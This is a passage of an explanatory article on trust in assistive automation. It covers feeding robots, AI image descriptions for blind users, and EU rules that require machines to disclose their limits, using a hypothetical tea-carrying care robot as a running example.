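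Such a trial would need about 44 billion kilometres of driving in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall in severe crashes at the Swedish motorway rate. Counting minor crashes would give an answer sooner, but it could make automation look safer than it is if automation prevents many small bumps and causes a few collisions at full speed. Manufacturers' records could cover the distance if manufacturers log when the automation is on and learn about every crash, which Ford did not.

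The trial could include a third group who steer themselves while the car monitors both them and the road, intervening only if they miss something. If this group had as few crashes as the group with automation, drivers would not need to give up control and then take it back to get the safety benefit.

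## Assistance for people who cannot check the result or take over

The drivers in the test-track experiments could see the obstacle and could have steered around it. Disabled people who rely on an assistive system can often either see a problem or act on it, but not both. Someone who cannot move their arms and eats with a robot's help can see the fork heading for their eye but cannot push it away. A blind person whose phone describes a medicine bottle can put the bottle back but cannot see that the phone has misread the dose.

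### One bite from a robot arm

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot arm that feeds people meals they choose. The arm holds a fork and is mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table. Somebody else has to set it up and cut the food into bite-sized pieces. The user then controls the arm from a web page on a phone or tablet, using a stylus, their voice or a joystick they move with their mouth.

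By default, the robot waits for a command between the main steps:

| Step | What the robot does | What can go wrong | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing food | Shows the plate and outlines the food the user taps | It outlines the wrong thing | Tap again or pick another outline |
| Picking it up | Chooses one of seven ways to skewer the food | The fork misses, or the food falls off | Send the fork back to try again, or steer it |
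| Moving to the mouth | Finds the user's face and approaches in a straight line | It can't find the face, or stops too far away | Pause, change the settings or steer |
| Giving the bite | Holds the fork at the mouth | The user coughs or takes only part of the bite | Keep the fork waiting or send it away |

The arm also stops automatically if the force on the fork exceeds a limit. Near the face, that limit is 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The fork has to touch something before the limit can trigger a stop, so it protects the eyes less well than the lips. A separate program checks the sensors and the emergency stop, and the arm halts if it goes half a second without an all-clear from that program.

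People who give commands by voice or mouth joystick can't do so while they are chewing or talking, and background noise can stop voice control from working at any time. The emergency stop is therefore a separate button, which the researchers place where the user can press it.

### How much the robot should decide

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with limited movement tried an earlier feeding arm in a laboratory. It served them pieces of apple, strawberry and melon. In the mode with the least autonomy, the user chose the food, the angles at which the fork entered the food and approached the mouth, and when it set off. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of the last three decisions. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the robot fail and then recover on the next attempt.

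Neither the participants' ratings nor those of eight more people who watched videos differed significantly between modes. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that people have no preference. The comparison also favoured user control, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any angle the user chose would work, whereas at home users would sometimes choose badly too.

The participants' comments are more informative. One said, "I didn't like having it do step by step", and wanted to give a single command and leave everything but the speed to the robot. Another preferred autonomy but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure. In a meal of 24 bites, making four decisions per bite would require 96 commands. If the robot instead needs one command per bite, fails to pick up the food a quarter of the time and asks one question after each failure, the user gives about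 32 commands and answers in total.

Complete manual control would be worse than either. One participant, who owned a robot arm with no automation, estimated that he would need 45 minutes to get one piece of fruit to his mouth with it. Trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

Participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Those with the most severe impairments rated the robot as more useful than the others did. One of them said that it had limitations but "totally beats going hungry". Relying on an imperfect robot is reasonable in that position, because the more a person gains from its help, the less often it has to succeed to be worth using. For the same reason, a manufacturer can't treat disabled people's willingness to use a robot as evidence that the robot is good.

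Two participants could barely move their necks, so the robot had to put the food inside their mouths. If they pressed an emergency stop while the fork was in their mouth, it might stay there, and they could not pull away. They would need a control that withdraws the fork as well as one that stops it. The study's voice interface would have been a poor choice for either control, because every command had to begin with "Alexa, ask the robot to". In the laboratory, an operator sat beside the robot ready to stop it.

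### Meals outside the laboratory

In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explained that laboratory tests let researchers study one part of the system while controlling the rest of the meal, but miss the variety of real meals. Five disabled people and Jonathan Ko, a community researcher who had helped design the newer arm, each used it to eat a meal in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria.

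| Meal | Successful pick-ups | Typical time per bite | Problems the user fixed | Times researchers intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza and broccoli | 15 of 19 | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 |
| Chicken and salad | 24 of 37 | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 |
| Sandwich and brownies | 31 of 45 | 1 min | 7 | 7 |
| Chicken and potatoes | 30 of 34 | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| Salmon and sprouts | 23 of 29 | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 |
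| Beef and tofu (Ko) | 14 of 18 | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 75% of attempts. Bhattacharjee's participants said they would tolerate that failure rate, but two of the six meals had a higher rate than they would accept. The robot was much more reliable at bringing the food to the mouth, succeeding 94% of the time for one person and 100% for the rest. The meals were slow compared with the 18 to 30 seconds that people without disabilities take over a bite.

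Users fixed 47 problems themselves, about two thirds of the total. Researchers intervened 24 times, for example to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart the software. At home, a carer would have to deal with these problems, and might not know how to restart the software. Some of the interventions may have been avoidable, because the researchers had not shown users how to steer the arm directly.

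Five of the six were confident they would stay safe. They also generally rated the robot above human carers for control and independence, though its usability grades ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who could already feed himself with another technique.

### Ten meals at home

Ko, who is paralysed from the neck down, then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in his wheelchair and some in bed. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a carer only had to stand by and help now and then.

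The house caused problems that the campus had not. Lamps, windows and white surfaces interfered with the software that detected Ko's face. Once, it mistook reflections on his forehead for a face, so a carer put a cap on his head. In some lighting, Ko did not want the robot to approach by itself because the fork might come near his eyes, so he steered it. This took many separate movements until he found a starting position from which rotating one joint brought the fork to his mouth, which he could do with one button.

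Damage in transit had also shifted the camera slightly. An error of less than 3 degrees put the fork 5 millimetres off centre, which made some food roll away. Ko sometimes let the robot move the fork above the food, then paused it and did the rest himself. He said that without this option he would have wanted to tell the robot, "Oh, stop. Just give me regular control." In half of the meals, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites without such help.

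He had hoped to eat while working but couldn't, which he blamed on his "over-expectation to not pay attention to the robot". He could listen to television while watching the fork, but he couldn't read, and he types by dictation, which is impossible while chewing. Within five days he had learned which activities he could do while supervising the robot.

Ko's success is hard to generalise because he had worked on the system for a long time and is a co-author of the paper. Researchers also set up the robot for every meal and monitored its software. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that users and carers still need a way to diagnose faults, such as an explanation of what went wrong and how to fix it. Ko thought his carers would reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if setting up took too long.

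Home tests of feeding robots remain small. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, fed himself at home with an earlier system. More recently, two care recipients each ate three meals at home with a system they could adapt to their preferences. The kinds of failure will vary with the utensil. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) collected users' concerns about robots that feed people with a spoon, including how much food the robot takes and whether it can carry the food safely.

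### Wrong descriptions that seem to make sense

Ko could see the fork miss a carrot, but a blind person who asks an app what is in a picture has only the app's answer. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge such answers by giving six blind Twitter users 14 posts with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned the users that some would be.

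In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people thought "our best days are behind us" and that they should be proved wrong. The picture showed her walking on stage, but the caption described it, with low confidence, as a man doing a trick on a skateboard. One woman decided the man must be older, which would fit the message. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and always asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she admitted she would probably have shared this one. As in Salem's experiment with the faulty home robot, what people said about their trust predicted poorly what they would do.

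Filling in details like this is often sensible because captions leave things out, but it also makes a wrong caption seem right. Another participant said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). People rated how much each caption improved their understanding of the picture.

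| Average rating out of 5 | Caption fitted the post | Caption did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed the chance of being right | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Stressed the chance of being wrong | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Only people who heard the chance of error treated the two kinds of caption differently, although the chance of being correct carries the same information. Which chance the app stressed seems to have mattered more than whether it used a number or words.

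The effect was small, and a caption that fits its post may still be wrong. All four captions that didn't fit their posts were false, but so were two of the four that did. One of these described a bear swimming in the water, under a request for wildlife photos, but the picture showed two otters. The wording usefully made people more suspicious of odd captions, but it did not help them notice plausible mistakes. Stated confidence could also mislead. The software reported 98% confidence that a picture showed a horse in a field, but the post was about an alligator on a golf course and the picture showed the alligator.

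### How blind people check

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, nearly all of them totally blind, who regularly used apps that read text or describe scenes. The participants described four ways of checking the apps' output: testing an app on familiar things where a mistake does little harm, using their other senses, asking sighted people, and comparing apps or devices.

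Each method catches different mistakes. Testing an app on a familiar tin of soup shows how well it reads that tin, but the result may not apply to other labels. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%. Someone who tested it on English packaging could easily trust it too much with a relative's letter in Arabic. People can tell shampoo from a cleaning product by smell, but not a 6 mg tablet from an 8 mg one.

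A sighted person can check almost anything but may be busy, and having to ask takes away some of the independence the app was meant to provide. The woman who checked pictures with her daughter said her daughter was getting tired of it. Services that connect users to sighted volunteers or paid agents help, but they can be slow or expensive.

Developers often explain an AI's answer with a heat map laid over the picture, which is useless to somebody who can't see it. Many robot warnings are also useless to blind people, who could not, for example, see a NEO's light rings change colour when an Expert connected. A blind user can hear a spoken confidence rating, but Alharbi's participants disagreed about whether they wanted one. Some thought it would let them discard bad results quickly, while others expected it to interrupt what they were doing. Participants also wanted better guidance on aiming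 the camera, which could prevent some mistakes, and a way to challenge and correct results.

### Comparing several descriptions

Comparing apps takes time, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their program uses three AI models to generate three descriptions each of the same picture. Another model splits the nine descriptions into single claims, groups those about the same thing and lists the differences. A table top might be described as "marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) or glass (3 of 3 Claude)". A shorter summary lists where the models' descriptions agree, where they disagree and which details come from only one model.

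Fifteen blind or visually impaired people tried three versions with nine difficult pictures, including a medicine label and a graph. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rightly identified as false or unverifiable | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly identified as such | 5 | 17 | 13 |
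| Average perceived reliability out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues report that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version of nine descriptions as with a single description. This probably exaggerates the benefit, since nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find. More convincingly, people were also more accurate in the claims they questioned. Excluding matters of opinion, about 88% of those claims were false or unverifiable with the combined version, compared with 78% with a single description.

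The lower reliability ratings are harder to interpret because the study did not check them against the descriptions' actual accuracy. A rating of 3.93 might be about right or too low. A better test would be to ask people what dose was on the label, with and without the comparison, and count the right answers.

When people had only one description, they most often doubted a claim because it lacked detail. Detail is a poor guide, since a model can invent it. When people had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreement between them, which misses mistakes that the models share. Suppose each of three models misreads a dose one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong one time in a thousand. But if half of each model's mistakes come from blurred photos that mislead all three in the same way, they agree on the wrong dose about one time in twenty.

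Blind people can already partly check a result by taking another photo from a different angle. Chen's program does not do this, although the researchers list it as a possible way to produce variation. For medicine, even several photos may not be enough, and a braille label or a call to the pharmacist would be a more independent check.

### When caution takes away choice

A developer could avoid many of these mistakes by making the app describe only what it identifies with high confidence, but MacLeod's participants disagreed about whether they wanted this. One wanted fewer details if she could rely on them. Another, who had just learned how wrong the captions could be, still said, "I think I'd rather have more information that could be wrong", because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. If an app reads a blurred label as "6 or 8 mg", he learns that the label shows a dose and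 that he needs to check it, whereas he has nothing to judge if the app gives no reading. Fourteen of Chen's 15 participants preferred variations to a single description.

Ko had a similar problem with the feeding arm. Its software rejected any planned movement that turned a joint too far, and from some positions this ruled out every route to the food. He could steer the arm himself, so he moved it to a better starting position and carried on eating. Without that control, he would have had to wait for somebody to feed him.

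People may want control even when it brings no practical advantage. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a small study in which disabled people preferred to control a robot manually, although this took more effort than the automatic mode and was no faster on average. The robot's performance hardly affected their satisfaction when they controlled it manually, but their satisfaction fell sharply when it made mistakes in automatic mode.

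But more choices can be a burden. When the researchers discussed letting Ko describe the obstacles around him to the robot, he replied, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." He was happy to adjust the arm's resting position because he could try each change and see the result. The robot's settings also let the user decide, for each step, whether it should wait for a command or continue by itself. Someone could let it return to the plate automatically after each bite but require a command before the fork approaches their face.

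## Rules that require machines to disclose their limits

Jonathan Ko helped design the arm that fed him, so he started with a good idea of what it did badly. Most people who get a care robot will know only what the manufacturer tells them and what they find out by using it. European law requires manufacturers to disclose a good deal about hazards and correct use, but very little about how often the machine succeeds.

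To compare the rules, suppose a company in the EU sells a wheeled robot that carries hot tea from the kitchen to Maria, who is 82 and can't get out of her armchair quickly. One neural network steers the arm that holds the mug. Another detects people so the robot can stop before it hits them. The robot sometimes spills tea from an open mug, especially when it crosses a rug.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

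The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. (A European Parliament summary gives 14 January, the date before a correction.) Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet.

One of these rules covers any machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that operates with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt the machine to respond appropriately to people, in words or gestures, and to explain its planned actions clearly to operators, such as "what it is going to do and why".

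Maria's robot could arguably comply by saying "I'm bringing the tea you asked for", even if it often spills the tea, because the requirement covers the robot's plans and not its limits. The requirement appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. It also protects only operators, meaning people who operate, move, clean or repair the machine. Maria counts as an operator if she gives the robot commands, but a grandson playing on the rug does not. And since the regulation does not define "self-evolving", the company could argue that the requirement does not apply to a network that stops learning before sale. An inspector could check that the robot announces its plans, but would have to test people to find out whether they understand the announcements.

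Under the same list, manufacturers are to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fits Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long. A robot that is safe only if Maria watches it all the way from the kitchen would seem to conflict with this rule.

Other parts of the annex may protect her better. Manufacturers must first remove hazards or reduce them by design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks. The company should therefore consider a mug with a lid, or cooler tea, before it writes a warning. It must also take particular care to prevent the robot from dropping what it holds, including when the power or network fails. The annex allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting every objective in full.

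The instructions must cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the remaining risks and what to do after an accident or breakdown. Consumers must get the essential safety information on paper, and the wording must suit the general education of likely users. Sales material must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. An inspector can check much of this without testing the machine. For example, if a promotional video shows the robot carrying an open mug across a rug and the manual forbids it, the inspector can easily demonstrate the contradiction.

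The annex requires manufacturers to report noise in detail, but it does not require a success rate. If the sound level at the operator's position exceeds 70 decibels, the instructions must state the level, its uncertainty, the measuring method and the test conditions. Manufacturers could report spills in the same way, which would give Maria's family a spill rate that the instructions do not currently have to include.

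The company must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by the robot's safety software and keep the data for a year. These records might show where the robot fails to detect people, but their only purpose under the regulation is to demonstrate compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request.

### Remote supervisors and household appliances

For mobile machines that work without an operator constantly involved, the annex requires a remote supervisory function "where relevant". The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when a present or impending danger requires them to intervene. This is the closest the annex comes to regulating a handback. It doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, which matters if many robots need help at once.

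Supervisors may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. A remote operator who steers a robot through a chore, as 1X's Experts do, probably counts as a driver rather than a supervisor. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. An inspector could test this by cutting the connection while the robot is holding a full mug.

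These requirements apply only if the robot counts as machinery. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot that carries tea to a frail person looks less like an ordinary appliance, but a humanoid sold for laundry and washing-up could be hard to classify. Excluded robots must still be safe under other laws, but Annex III does not require their manufacturers to make them communicate their planned actions.

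### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act come closer to requiring providers to state what a system can and cannot do. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

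If these articles applied to Maria's robot, the company would have to disclose how well the robot carries tea and that it does worse on rugs. But Article 13 is written for "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A care agency that supplied the robot would be a deployer, but Maria would not be if she bought it herself. She would presumably receive the same instructions, but Article 13 would not require the company to make them comprehensible to her.

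In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which machines the two articles cover. It also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to most robots.

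| Product | Main safety rules | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot that counts as machinery | Machinery Regulation | Not directly, but equivalent requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that counts as a household appliance | Low-voltage or radio equipment rules | Probably not |
| Feeding arm sold as a medical device | Medical Device Regulation | From 2 August 2028, if an outside body must assess it |
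| Car with partial automation | Vehicle approval rules | Not directly |

For machinery, the Commission must add the equivalent requirements to Annex III. The company only has to meet the existing annex until those requirements apply, which could be more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

Even then, the new requirements may not cover the network that steers the arm and spills the tea. They will apply to high-risk AI, which broadly means AI that is either a product requiring outside assessment or a safety component of such a product. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. The network that detects people may qualify, but the one that steers the arm is there to deliver tea rather than to protect anyone. Under the 2026 changes, an AI system can count as a safety component if its failure would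 endanger health, whatever its purpose, so the company could not simply dismiss the arm as a convenience. It is unclear, though, whether that would bring the arm's network within the rules.

Manufacturers wanted machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct reach. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, says the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It also complains that makers of medical devices still face both sets of rules. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights group EDRi objects that machinery law was not designed for the full range of AI risks, and that companies could describe a harmful system as mere optimisation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, says the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

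The move could improve the instructions for Maria's robot. The Machinery Regulation's instructions are for users, including consumers, so requiring them to state accuracy would inform people the AI Act does not count as deployers. However, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. If the Commission copies only the general duty to describe limitations, a sentence about hot liquids might be enough to comply.

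The delay does not cover the AI Act's separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. That duty would not help Maria judge the robot, because she could know that it uses AI and still not know when it will spill.

### Partial automation in cars

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial driving automation. The EU applies it, but the United States does not. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford are not binding.

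Manufacturers must design these systems to keep drivers engaged and discourage overreliance. The car must monitor the driver and, no later than about five seconds after they look away from the road, prompt them to look back. Manufacturers must also explain the systems' limits in language non-specialists can understand, and must not mislead customers about what the systems can do. Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor how the systems perform and report safety-critical events.

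These duties are easier to check than a general requirement to be comprehensible. A tester can look away from the road and time the alert, or compare an advertisement with the system's limits. But the timing test shows only that the alert works. Ford's alert worked and still did not keep the San Antonio driver's eyes on the road. Such an alert also would not have corrected what Victor's drivers expected their car to do.

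A later amendment lets cars start some manoeuvres, such as a motorway lane change, without a command from the driver. The driver then makes fewer decisions, which Endsley and Kiris linked to a loss of awareness.

### Voluntary standards

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from an international engineering association, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. On the scale for users, the levels above zero are roughly as follows:

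| Level | What the user gets | Example for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information with example situations | A manual describing a trip across a rug |
| 2 | Interactive training | A practice session with cold water |
| 3 | An explanation of what the system just did | "Why did you stop?" |
| 4 | An explanation of what it would do | "What would you do if the mug had no lid?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user | Advice that changes as Maria learns |

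An inspector can check whether a robot has these functions. Level 4 is the most useful for learning about a robot's limits, because Maria can ask before any tea spills. But a language model could answer her fluently even if no test results support the answer, and a high level doesn't prove that she understood the answer. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The 2014 edition of the safety standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants like Maria's. Its revision broadens the scope to service robots. The 2014 edition addresses physical hazards, information for users, and harm from a robot's wrong decisions. Manufacturers can reduce that harm by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one, for example with a lidded mug. The standard does not cover robots that are medical devices.

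ISO 13482 is also voluntary, but standards can gain legal weight. If the EU recognises a standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the requirements it covers. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until they do, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science.

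### A manual, a warning and a measured limit

The company could tell Maria about the risk in three ways. The manual could state that hot drinks cause burns and that the robot is not for uneven floors. The robot could say "I'm bringing your tea. It's hot." Or the company could measure how often the robot spills in different conditions and publish the results. Suppose it tests 300 trips in each of three:

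| Condition | Trips with a spill | Highest plausible spill rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug with a lid | 0 | 1.0% |
| Open mug, smooth floor | 3 | 2.6% |
| Open mug, crossing a rug | 24 | 11% |

The last column matters because even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. After 300 trips without a spill, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about seven spills a year at two cups a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 trips without a spill.

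The three forms of disclosure would satisfy different requirements:

| Requirement | Manual | Spoken warning | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Required, for risks that remain after design | Helps to communicate planned actions | Not required, but useful in the risk assessment |
| Article 13, if it applied | Too vague without accuracy figures | Not enough | Supplies the figures |
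| Article 14, if it applied | Helps people understand the limits | Helps if there is time to intervene | Helps if people can interpret it |
| IEEE 7001, for users | Level 1, if it includes example situations | No level on its own | No level on its own |

The results would be most useful if the robot acted on them. It could tell Maria, "This mug has no lid, and I spill about one in twelve when I cross the rug. Shall I go round?" But Maria can't jump out of the way, and she may accept the risk just to get her tea. Refusing to carry an open mug over the rug would be safer, and the Machinery Regulation supports that choice because it puts safer design ahead of warnings.

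### Evidence that people understood

Most of these rules govern what the manufacturer provides. The Machinery Regulation requires instructions to be "clear, understandable and legible", but Annex III does not require the company to test them on anyone. Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar weakness. An inspector can confirm that a carer's training mentions automation bias, but cannot tell from the training slides whether the carer will notice when the robot is wrong.

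EU medicines law goes further by requiring companies to consult patients on the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline, a test of the leaflet is satisfactory if 90% of participants can find a piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it, which is about 16 people in 20.

The tea company could run a similar test by describing six trips, with and without a lid or a rug, to people of Maria's age and asking which ones they would allow. A good result would show that they understood the limits, but the crashes among Victor's trained drivers suggest that they might still not act on them. The company would also need to watch people use the robot after several weeks without a spill and count how often they give it an open mug. Even a result of 16 in 20 would leave four people who might be scalded, which is another reason not to rely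 on information alone.

### Overload and changing software

Manufacturers worry that more disclosure will mean more warnings that nobody reads. The Machinery Regulation partly reflects this concern, since it forbids overloading operators with information. But a company that fears liability has a reason to mention every conceivable hazard, and a warning about rugs is easy to miss among 80 others. When the robot speaks its warnings, people also tire of hearing them. A short list of the conditions in which the robot most often fails would probably help a user more than a long list or repeated spoken warnings.

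The Machinery Regulation requires instructions to identify the product model but not the software version, and its definition of instructions refers to information provided when the machine goes on sale or into service. Its rules on substantial modification cover only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A planned software update could therefore double the number of spills without clearly creating a duty to send Maria new instructions.

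Manufacturers can reasonably object that retesting everything after each update would delay improvements, including safety fixes. For the tea robot, though, the work looks manageable. At three minutes a trip, 3,000 trips take 150 hours, or 15 hours with ten robots. Testing a general-purpose humanoid on hundreds of chores would be far more expensive, so its manufacturer might retest only the chores that an update is likely to affect and those where a mistake could injure someone. The Machinery Regulation already requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely. The company could publish its measured limits for each version and have the robot tell Maria when a limit changes.

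Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a medical device such as a feeding arm before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting Articles 13 and 14 until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies that want to avoid the new duties a reason to put off major improvements.
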